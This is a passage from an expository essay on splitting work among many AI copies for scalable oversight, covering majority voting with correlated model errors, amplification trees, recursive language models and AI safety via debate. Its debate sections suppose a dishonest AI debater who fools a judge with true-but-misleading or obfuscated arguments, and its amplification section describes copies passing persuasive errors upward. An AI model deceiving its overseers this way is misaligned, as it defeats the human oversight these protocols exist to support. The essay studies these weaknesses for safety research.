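| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.04% |

A requester who believed the errors were independent would expect nine workers to be wrong on fewer than one question in a thousand, but they would actually be wrong on about one in twenty.

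Anchan and Sen also show that the correlation between workers' errors does not by itself determine this lower limit. Suppose one question in six is misleading, and each worker gets misleading questions wrong 60 per cent of the time but never errs on the others. Each worker is still wrong 10 per cent of the time overall, and the correlation between two workers' errors is about 0.56, close to the 0.5 in the table. But majority voting now raises the error rate, to 10.8 per cent with three workers and to 16.7 per cent with a very large crowd, which gets every misleading question wrong.

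When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the workers who are wrong split their votes among different answers.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks, ordered by size, from the first of three pegs to the third, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). The best reasoning models of the time could reliably solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate soon fell to zero as more were added.

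Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. Each call received a fixed rule for choosing moves, the position of every disk and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system repeated the call until one answer had k more votes than any other, then passed that answer to the call for the next move.

Let p be the chance that a single vote is right, and suppose that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

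pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

This is because each sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair, so the odds that the right answer wins are also (p / (1 − p))ᵏ to 1.

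The table shows the results for a model that is right 99 per cent of the time on each call.

| Lead required | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of a million correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The lead in votes needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes on each step.

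Splitting the task finely makes this affordable. If one call made 100 moves, two votes would match only if all 100 moves did. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, such a call would be entirely right 37 per cent of the time, and a call that made 500 moves less than 1 per cent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. Their result gives a reason other than specialisation to divide work, which is that small answers are easier to compare.

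The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a required lead of three. About one in a thousand of the model's short answers was wrong, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the whole puzzle. The system solved it without error.

It also threw away answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time. They were too rare to affect average accuracy much, but errors clustered on certain steps. If the system had kept such answers, the first two votes would both have been wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected by chance. Even with this filter, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

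The result depends on conditions that few jobs meet. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the rule for choosing moves, so the model had to carry out a plan but not make one. It needed only the positions of the disks and the previous move to find the next move. Errors also had to be nearly independent, and the right answer had to be more likely than any wrong one.

Anchan and Sen explain why it matters so much that each call receives everything it needs. If every handoff multiplies the chance of success by e^(−h), a million handoffs multiply it by e^(−1,000,000h), however reliable the votes are. Even if h is one in a million, the chance of success cannot exceed 37 per cent. Handoffs like those in their ledger experiment would make success practically impossible. Copying figures at Shinsei Bank nearly meets the conditions for a million-step vote, but planning a tram line does not.

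### How often models make the same mistake

Repeated calls to one model share its training, so asking different models is a natural way to make errors more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much this helps, using models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

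Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer counts as making the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's errors.

The study also found that when one model inspected another's answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. The inspecting model marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

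These figures describe cases where both models are wrong, but how well a voting system works also depends on how often that happens. Suppose two models each miss 10 questions out of 100, and only two of those questions are the same, with both models giving the same wrong answer to each. They agree on 100 per cent of their shared errors, but those are only 2 of the 18 questions that at least one model missed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a measure like the second one, which counts every case where at least one model is wrong.

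*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) directly tests voting. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair because the vote included weaker models. But 15 independent voters who were each right only 75 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98 per cent of questions, so shared mistakes must have made the vote much less accurate.

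A model's confidence is not a reliable warning either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each also tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample is small, and in one comparison the number of shared wrong answers was not significantly higher than chance. Still, asking a model again or asking one from another company would not have exposed these errors. The models may share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text, just as the logarithm tables shared errors because they all derived from one book.

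### Checkers who rely on one another

Adding checkers can also change how carefully each one works. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the plants less secure.

Sagan described three ways that extra guards could make a plant less secure. The first is a common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, an extra guard might be an insider who lets thieves past all the others. If one guard in a thousand would do this, a plant with ten guards has about a 1 per cent chance of employing at least one, and a plant with a hundred has nearly a 10 per cent chance. The second is shirking, in which each guard assumes that somebody else will respond, much as psychologists have found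 that people make less effort in groups. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer.

Adding a second inspector can let more errors through if both inspectors shirk. An inspector who catches 90 per cent of errors misses 10 per cent. Two equally careful inspectors working independently would miss only 1 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other will also look, and catches only 60 per cent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. The two do worse than the one careful inspector if each catches less than about 68 per cent.

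There is limited evidence that these effects occur in practice. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with increasing numbers of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggested other ways adding guards could backfire, such as making them feel less valued as team members. He cited interviews with guards and other sources as some evidence that this had happened at American plants. But he also pointed out that such arguments show only that managers need to think carefully about how many guards to use, and more guards might still make a plant substantially safer.

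Shirking is easier to prevent among copies of a model than among guards, who can see each other. A designer can avoid telling each copy that others are answering the same question. This doesn't reduce common-mode errors, since whatever misleads one copy is likely to mislead the rest.

### Mistakes that every voter inherits

Even voters whose errors are independent can all be wrong if they are given the wrong question. Suppose three engineers estimate the cost of a tram tunnel from the same two pages, which say the ground is dry. All three do the sums correctly and agree on 12 million. If the ground is wet, their agreement shows only that nobody made an arithmetic mistake.

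The Tower of Hanoi run has the same weakness. The rule that Meyerson and colleagues put in every prompt works for an even number of disks, but with 21 disks it would move the stack to the middle peg instead of the third. Even if every call followed the rule and every vote were unanimous, the puzzle would still be unsolved after more than two million moves.

Sometimes each piece is right on its own and the error comes from splitting the work. In one of the texts that Soylent shortened, two passages in the same sentence went to different workers. One worker cut a phrase in brackets and the other cut the main phrase, and the two cuts did not match. A vote on either passage could not reliably catch this, because each cut might have been fine without the other.

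Voting can therefore catch a slip inside a piece if most voters don't make the same one. To catch a mistake in how the work was divided, somebody has to look at how the pieces fit together or reach the answer another way. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' study, coordinating agents kept teams about as reliable as single agents. They could do some of this checking because they saw what every agent sent back. Lardner thought duplicate calculations were a better check if the two people used different methods. In de Prony's workshop, two groups working from the same wrong formula would have produced identical wrong tables.

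Some tasks have a quick test that checks all the work at once. Babbage's machine built each number in a table from the ones before it, so he could compare the last number on a page with a value he had calculated separately. If they matched, he could trust the whole page. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, anyone can see whether the full stack of disks is on the right peg. A city that receives advice about its tram system has no such test, and may learn that the advice was bad only after the trams have been running for years.

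Meyerson and colleagues suggest having agents vote on how to split a task, as they do on other steps. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, some agents proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and others voted on the proposals, with promising results. There are well-known correct ways to split a multiplication, so a vote can weed out a bad proposal that only a few agents would accept. But if most of the agents overlook the same connection between two parts of a tram line, they will vote for a split that leaves it out.

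## Which losses carry over to amplification

In an amplification tree, a missing connection between two parts of a tram line can go unnoticed at every level, because each copy receives only its own question and the answers to its subquestions.

### One question down the tree and back

H asks which of two tram designs is better and splits the question into usefulness, cost and risk. The copy that receives the cost question sees only "Which design costs less in total?" and the pages of the plans it opens, not what H has asked the other copies. Further down the cost branch, a copy looks up the price of trams for design A, finds one price for a 30-metre model and another for a 45-metre model, and takes the lower. In the usefulness branch, a different copy looks up how many passengers a tram holds and takes the figure for the 45-metre model.

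Each copy has given a correct figure. As the answers pass up to H, other copies combine them with more figures, and H reads that design A carries more passengers and costs less, although neither model of tram does both.

Someone has to see both figures to notice the mismatch, and that can happen only where the two branches meet. For any one of the 243 bottom questions, the table shows how many of the other 242 have branches that meet its branch at each point. It also shows how often a detail from each of the two branches would still be present there if every copy that combines answers kept a given detail 80 per cent of the time.

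| Where the branches meet | Other bottom questions | Summaries each detail has passed through | Chance that both details survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Level 3 | 6 | 1 | 64% |
| Level 2 | 18 | 2 | 41% |
| Level 1 | 54 | 3 | 26% |
| Level 0 (H) | 162 | 4 | 17% |

For two-thirds of the pairs, only H at the top could compare the details, and usually at least one detail has been lost before the answers get there. A good split puts closely linked questions under the same parent. H can also ask a follow-up question, such as which tram the cost figure assumes, but an answer like "design A costs less" gives H no reason to ask it.

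Training can hide the assumption completely. Once X has been trained on sessions in which H or H′ chose how to split the questions, it answers the cost question in a single step and may base its answer on the shorter tram without recording this anywhere.

### Whether the human evidence applies

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued from everyday experience of organisations that such a tree would work badly. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. Its supporters reply that HCH, unlike real bureaucracies, would have no office politics, but Wentworth thought that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help. He thought their organisations fail because good coordination and good interfaces are scarce, and that copies of a person would be short of both too. He described the piece as a one-sided statement of his intuitions, not his considered judgement.

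Wentworth also cited Ought's programming relay, in which each player had ten minutes according to the write-up, though he tentatively recalled five. A participant had told him that progress mostly didn't accumulate and that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem alone. The write-up also reports few successes, but on at least one problem the players built on each other's work.

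His other examples came from business. In one, a company owner who knows what a contract should achieve works with a lawyer who knows contract law. Wentworth expected their contract to be worse than one written by an owner who also knows the law. People have had centuries and strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he saw no good general solution.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed, based on his experience of engineering teams. He wrote that ten people can design a better product than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their understanding of the task overlaps heavily. The overlap matters because the best solution to a laser problem is sometimes a different algorithm, which a person who knows only about lasers won't find. He argued that replacing the ten with a hundred people who each have a tenth of the time would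 wreck the project.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, thought Wentworth's argument relied too heavily on institutions whose members want different things. He argued that economic theories of why firms exist and why markets waste resources all assume such differences. Without them, most of the waste in the models would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large firms exist. Copies of one person would not compete for credit or promotion. Dai was still sceptical about HCH, partly because of Wentworth's argument, and mainly objected to how confident Wentworth was.

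Wentworth answered that people who share goals still need information. People can learn from a price how much a resource is worth elsewhere, which is useful even if they all want the same result. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant in the discussion described a shared house early in the pandemic whose members trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and most of the negotiation stopped.

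Dai granted that finding out other people's costs takes work, but HCH has unlimited free labour to do it. He asked why shared goals and free labour together would not be enough.

In Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiments, two copies of the same AI model had the same goal and could send each other everything they knew. The weakest models still succeeded about half as often in pairs as alone, and conflicting interests can't explain that loss. Dai's argument does fit the coal face, where most of the extra work came from groups that earned more by leaving a mess for the next group. Removing conflicts of interest would therefore remove a large loss in some organisations but change little in others.

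### One protocol for every copy

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, agreed with Dai and added other differences between a company and a tree of copies. A company has to teach its procedures to each employee, so the effort grows with the number of people, whereas designers can develop an elaborate protocol once and use it for every copy of a model. Shah also thought, without much confidence, that the relay players could have done much better if they had agreed on a protocol in advance.

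He had predicted poor results before anyone played the relay. For one hard problem, he expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long as one person working alone, which meant over 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. He was more hopeful about problems that would take one person 45 minutes, and later said that 30-minute turns would have made him much more optimistic. Because a supporter of the general approach expected this failure, it is weak evidence against the approach.

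Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but replied that if the protocols make the difference between HCH and a failing bureaucracy, they should be central to the proposals, and researchers should urgently test them on people. He also doubted that a model imitating people would lack their political habits. Shah had in mind a model that tries to do its task at about a human level, without other human wants, and he thought producing such a model was the hard part.

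Shah also argued that amplification could involve far more agents than any bureaucracy has. If each agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰, and a tree of that size might use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any proposal by suggesting that things might change at a much larger scale.

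The number of levels also grows with each round. Anchan and Sen estimated a handoff loss of 0.036 in their ledger experiment, so about 96 per cent of the chance of success survives each handoff. With the same loss at each of a hundred successive levels, less than 3 per cent would survive. The estimate is very uncertain, and training might reduce the loss. But adding workers does not compensate for it unless some of them check what the others pass up.

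Wentworth thought that a large tree would also favour persuasive mistakes, even if every copy meant well. A copy far down might ignore its task and reply that whoever asked the top question urgently needs to know something else, then give a compelling argument. More convincing messages would be passed further up. Suppose copies make a thousand ordinary errors for every persuasive one, and each reader lets through 10 per cent of ordinary errors and 90 per cent of persuasive ones. After five readers, persuasive errors outnumber ordinary ones by about 59 to 1.

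Shah agreed that this could be a major problem, but he saw no good evidence that it would by itself make teams of agents useless. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if the copies could run experiments, which would let them test a convincing claim before passing it on. The two agreed that a small team of copies would probably do better than one copy alone, so they disagree most about very large trees, which nobody has tried.

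### Summarising a book in pieces

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification only on simple algorithmic tasks. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) applied a related method to whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They used versions of GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

A simple program cut the book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and continued until one summary covered the book. Each task also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to give the model some context from earlier in the book. People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They worked from the model's summaries of smaller parts and did not have to read the book. Collecting training examples from people who had read it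 would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

The model's summaries were generally sensible, and for about 5 per cent of books they matched the quality of summaries by people. But Wu and colleagues found that the summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentions a woman called Laura, whose breast cancer has spread to her bones, then moves on to American policy in the Middle East without explaining who she is. This summary, the highest rated of nine, came from a version of the model that had learned only by imitating people's summaries. The best summary from a version trained further on people's preferences was more coherent, but it started with the 2008 election and left out Obama's earlier life.

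The fixed split explains some of this. A copy that came across Laura could not ask who she was, but in full amplification H could ask a copy that had read the earlier chapters. The short context explains more, and current models can read a whole novel at once. Wu and colleagues therefore tested a weak form of amplification with a weak model.

They also found a problem that human organisations do not have in the same form. The model kept changing as it learned, so at the upper levels it read summaries that differed from those in its training. The problem was worse later in the book and higher in the tree. Extra training on the bottom level generally improved the summaries one level up.

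### Judges who see one step

Ought built Mosaic, an app for "recursive question-answering" (Ought, 2018), to test trees of questions with people. The relay, by contrast, let players divide the work however they liked. In a later experiment, Ought (2020) had people judge claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews without reading the reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

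Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence below it. At least four people judged each step, and the main claim counted as accepted only if every step passed. The table compares judges who saw the main claim alone with those who judged arguments of one or two levels.

| Levels of evidence | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Claims classified correctly |
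|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

After seeing the data, Ought chose a separate cut-off for accepting a step at each depth. Other cut-offs gave accuracies as low as 55 per cent, and the results do not establish that two levels are better than one. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to confirm it. The review made clear they were adults in their twenties, but only through remarks scattered across the text, so no quote short enough for the experiment could correct the impression.

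Another argument was meant to show that a reviewer was glad a film banned in China had spread its political message around the world. Its steps showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but not that the reviewer was glad about the political message. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. In eight of the nine false claims that passed at one cut-off, judges had failed to notice that evidence of this kind was missing, which a quote from the review cannot show.

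Judges also rejected true claims when the evidence was indirect. A review might convey that a film is good through a paragraph of description, with no single sentence that would persuade a judge. Ought expected larger trees to help, but larger trees have more steps that must all pass. A tree the size of the transport example has 121 steps that combine answers. If judges accept a valid step 99 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they accept all 121 only 30 per cent of the time.

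### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes the closest thing to a running amplification tree. The model receives only the length of a long text, a short extract and a programming environment that holds the rest. It writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call copies of a model on them. The code can make thousands of these calls in a loop and combine the results, so the main model doesn't have to read them all.

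Two important differences from amplification are that the model itself chooses how to split the task, without a person, and that in the main experiments nobody trained it on the results.

In these experiments, GPT-5 was the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled most of the calls. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5 reading the text directly, the system without calls to other copies, and the system with up to three levels of calls.

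| Task | GPT-5 alone | No calls | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large program | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Facts from 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Counts that depend on almost every line | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Lists that depend on pairs of lines | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero because the documents ran to between 6 and 11 million tokens, far more than it could read at once. Most of the improvement came from keeping the text outside the model and searching it with code. Dividing the work among copies of the model added only a few points, but it added much more when almost every line mattered, because a copy had to interpret each line and code alone could only search for keywords.

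The way the model split the task greatly affected its score. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on problems made of many linked steps. The recursive system raised its overall score from 38.7 to 50.6, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. With hints on how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6 and the mathematics score to 32.0. The workers were the same with and without the hints, so the loss in mathematics came from poor planning, which better instructions could fix.

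More levels did not always help. With the weaker Qwen3-Coder, the score on the counting task was 48 with one level of calls, 26 with two and 32 with three. The model often made errors in its code, as did copies that wrote code. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found a similar pattern with two other models. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on the same kind of counting task by reading the text directly, 60.0 with one level of calls and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0, 42.1 and 33.7 under the same three conditions, although its zero came from giving correct answers in the wrong format. Wang ran each test once with 20 questions, so only the large differences mean much.

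### Rules with exceptions

All four tasks in Zhang and colleagues' table let a copy do something useful with a small part of the text. Tax law is harder to divide this way, because one section may depend on a definition or an exception in another. In *DAR*, published in June 2026, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues gave models a set of rules and the facts of a case. They compared reading everything at once, a single agent that searched the rules in a file, and one version of a recursive language model. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1.

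| Task | Everything at once | Single agent with a file | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees, exact amount | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.125 |
| Tax owed, exact amount | 0.543 | 0.692 | 0.114 |
| Tax questions with a yes-or-no answer | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.683 |

The single agent also had to find the rules by searching, so keeping them outside the model did not cause the collapse. Interdependence could explain it, because the charge for a bag may depend on the route, the ticket and how many bags the passenger has already checked. One missed exception makes the total wrong, whereas a yes-or-no answer may still be right when some of the reasoning behind it is wrong.

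Dou and colleagues did not analyse where the recursive runs failed, so a fault in their setup could also explain some of the drop. They limited the setup to ten rounds and 50 calls and turned off GPT-5.1's extended reasoning. The result shows that a method that helps with very long texts can severely hurt a capable model's performance on a different kind of task, though it does not show that recursion always fails on legal rules.

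### Training models to divide work

If Shah's argument about protocols is right, training should reduce these losses. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) tested this in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. They trained a small model to run the recursive system on short tasks, then tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. Performance on the long tasks tracked performance on the short ones much more closely with the trained system than when the model read the text directly. The system had learned a way of dividing the work that applied at any length, and each copy still saw a familiar short piece.

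For harder tasks, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, work out how to divide each kind of task and build simpler practice problems that needed the same approach. They then trained a model with 27 billion parameters, mainly on records of the main copy's work. In some practice problems, calls to other copies were simulated with answers prepared in advance. Across eight difficult tests, the average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5, and the share of runs in which the model called other copies rose from 43 to 97 per cent.

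A further test gave the system four tasks in a row, and each correct answer unlocked the next task. The trained model completed all four 55.2 per cent of the time, mostly by working through them in one run. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy lowered this rate to 47.2 per cent, while training the model to delegate in this way raised it to 77.5 per cent. The same training lowered the original model's rate from 19.3 to 9.9 per cent, so learning to delegate helped only when the copies could already do each task.

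This is good evidence for Shah's claim that designers can work out a protocol once and give it to every copy. But the protocol came from a stronger model that had seen examples of each kind of task, much as Taylor's planners studied a job before writing the instruction card. That is a serious limitation for supervising AI, because if people need a more capable model to divide a question well, they also have to trust that model not to leave out the subquestion that would expose a problem.

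All these experiments measure capability, mostly against known answers. None included a model that tried to mislead the person at the top, or tested whether amplification would make such a model honest. Wu and colleagues came closest to testing supervision, because their judges assessed summaries of books they hadn't read.

### Whether stored knowledge replaces context

A worker on Mechanical Turk who edits a paragraph on genetics may know nothing about genetics. A copy of X probably knows some, and it brings this knowledge to every subquestion without anyone having to write it down. Training therefore removes much of the loss that comes from workers' ignorance of the subject. This knowledge also helps a copy decide what to ask. If it knows that tunnels cost more in wet ground, it can ask about the ground before estimating a price.

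A copy can't tell from general knowledge whether this particular ground is wet. What it learned in training is the same in every case, so it can't distinguish two cases that produce the same message, just like the colleague who had only a note about the tram routes.

A model can also answer from stored knowledge when it should use the context. In one of Wang's tests, DeepSeek had to find "special magic numbers", made up for the test, in a text. With two levels of calls, it replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Because these are real magic numbers, a reader who did not have the text would see nothing wrong with the answer.

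Training on many questions about the same two tram designs might store some of their details in X, but X would have no such details for a new design. To get the details of a case, a copy needs a longer message or access to the original documents. Recursive language models do well on long texts partly because the main copy can always go back to the text. The loss of context therefore carries over to amplification, but it is smaller than on a microtask platform, provided that copies can consult the documents and know when to do so.

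### Fit, planning and responsibility

The loss from pieces that do not fit together carries over almost in full, because it comes from the task. Two copies of X that know trams very well and have no interests of their own can still choose different trams. Byrnes's engineers avoided this problem by sharing much of what they knew. The equivalent for models is to give each copy more of the documents and the other copies' answers, but this brings back the long contexts that splitting was meant to avoid. On present evidence, the best choice for tasks like the one on airline fees is to leave the work whole.

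Separating planning from doing causes a smaller loss in amplification than it did on the conventional coal face, because H can change the plan after each answer and training can improve how questions are split. The process is weakest when a subquestion rests on a false assumption, because the copy answering it has to be able to report that and H has to be willing to start again. Amplification as Christiano and colleagues describe it permits this, but a model that learns from sessions in which every subquestion received a neat answer may not learn to report false assumptions.

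Losses that come from workers pursuing their own interests mostly disappear when the workers are copies of one model, although rewards can bring similar losses back. Wu and colleagues scored each summary separately and passed no reward between parts of the tree, so the model earned nothing extra for including a detail in its summary of chapter 3 that would matter in chapter 20. Amplification avoids some of this because X learns to reproduce the whole team's answer, but only if H's judgement of that answer is sound. Mistakes that workers share probably get worse, since copies tend to make the same errors.

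Dividing the work does make it easier to trace a statement to its source. OpenAI lists this as an advantage of its book summaries, because a person can follow a claim down the tree to the original passage. An omission is much harder to trace, since nobody knows which branch to look in. After training there is no tree, so if a city buys the wrong trams on the finished model's advice, investigators may have no chain of subquestions to follow and no copy's summary to compare with the plans.

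## Which losses carry over to debate

Debate can follow the same tree as amplification, but the two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, have both read all the plans for the two tram designs. Only the judge sees a small part of the case. Bob also gains by exposing mistakes in Alice's answer, while a copy of X in an amplification tree gains nothing by looking for mistakes in another branch.

Suppose Alice makes the claim that went unchallenged in the amplification tree. She says design A carries more passengers and costs less, but one figure is for a 45-metre tram and the other is for a 30-metre tram. Bob has both pages and only has to show them to the judge.

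### An opponent who has read everything

Bob can do this only if the rules let him object to two statements together. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), ran into this problem when they had people debate physics questions before judges who knew less physics. Their first judges, hired online, were often inattentive or reasoned badly. Later judges had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that the judges could not work out the debate questions alone.

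In the structured version of these debates, each side made several claims and the next round dealt with just one of them. A dishonest debater could make claims that were each true but misleading together, and the honest debater, who had to pick one, could find nothing wrong with it. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, which asked which overall answer is better given everything both sides have just claimed. Bob could pick that question, and the next round would be about whether Alice's two figures describe the same tram.

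Alice might also keep her claim vague. "Design A costs less" does not specify a tram, so she could wait to see what Bob attacks and then say she meant whichever tram suits her. To prevent this, the system saves a copy of Alice each time she makes a statement. Bob can later ask that copy what the statement meant, and the copy does not know where the debate went next. If one copy names the 30-metre tram and another the 45-metre tram, Bob can quote both to the judge. Barnes and Christiano call this cross-examination. They could not save copies of their human debaters, so they proposed questioning a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement.

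Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little a judge needs to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a long calculation, where each step combines two earlier results. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, its result and the two results it depends on, and checks that step. For a calculation of 1,048,576 steps, the number of yes-or-no digits the judge reads is

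log₂(1,048,576) + 3 = 23

An inspector who checked one step at random would find a single error about once in a million attempts. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that checking one of J requirements at random guarantees only a 1/J chance of catching a fault. The judge does much better because Bob knows where to point, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues ensure by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

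### A fault that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano found that, in practice, Bob often doesn't know which part of the argument to point to. They call this problem obfuscated arguments and illustrate it with prime numbers. A computer can quickly show that a large number isn't prime, without finding its factors, by checking that it lacks a property every prime has. But no one knows a fast way to find the factors of the product of two very large primes.

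Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains one. A small example is 8,051, which is 83 × 97. If it has any factors, at least one must be below 90, because 90 × 90 is more than 8,051. Alice claims that 8,051 has no factor in any of these intervals:

- 2 to 22
- 23 to 44
- 45 to 66
- 67 to 89

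Bob can discover by division that her claim about the last interval is false, but with a number of several hundred digits, he would have far too many divisions to do. From the quick test, Bob knows that one of Alice's claims is wrong, but he has to guess which. If Alice keeps splitting intervals into four, the chance that he guesses correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. Alice doesn't need to know where the factor is either. In the earlier example of counting the primes up to 1,024, Bob never had to guess, because he could count the primes in each half himself.

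Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. But they also give a method that works on ordinary questions. Suppose design A costs more, and both debaters know this from experience with similar lines. Alice claims that the ground under the river is dry, and that if it is dry, design A costs less. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. So exactly one of Alice's claims is false (the first if the ground is wet, the second if it is dry), and nobody can tell which without drilling.

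Alice can defend each claim the same way, with another fact that nobody knows. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims at the bottom of the tree, and one is false. If each unknown fact was as likely to be true as false, Bob can say only that any claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying.

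The judge can't reject a long argument just because an opponent says it must contain a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the tree for two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single claim.

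Checking parts one at a time fails on an obfuscated argument because the person who inspects the wrong part cannot tell it from the sound ones. Adding inspectors with the same knowledge would not help. The last players in Ought's 41-person programming relay were in a similar position, since they knew that the answer was wrong but not which line caused the error. The mismatched trams were a different problem, because both figures were correct and the fault appeared when somebody compared them.

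Amplification has an equivalent weakness, which came up in the discussion of *Debate update*. H may split a question into subquestions that X can't answer, and nobody can reliably tell the resulting tree from a sound one without examining all of it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

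### Prover-estimator debate

Alice could instead write out the whole argument in steps the judge can check, as in the doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023. But a calculation that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long once every step has to make sense to a person, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains. In prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers proposed in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the faulty part. He only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out a revised version, which corrects an error in the original main theorem. A debate has these steps:

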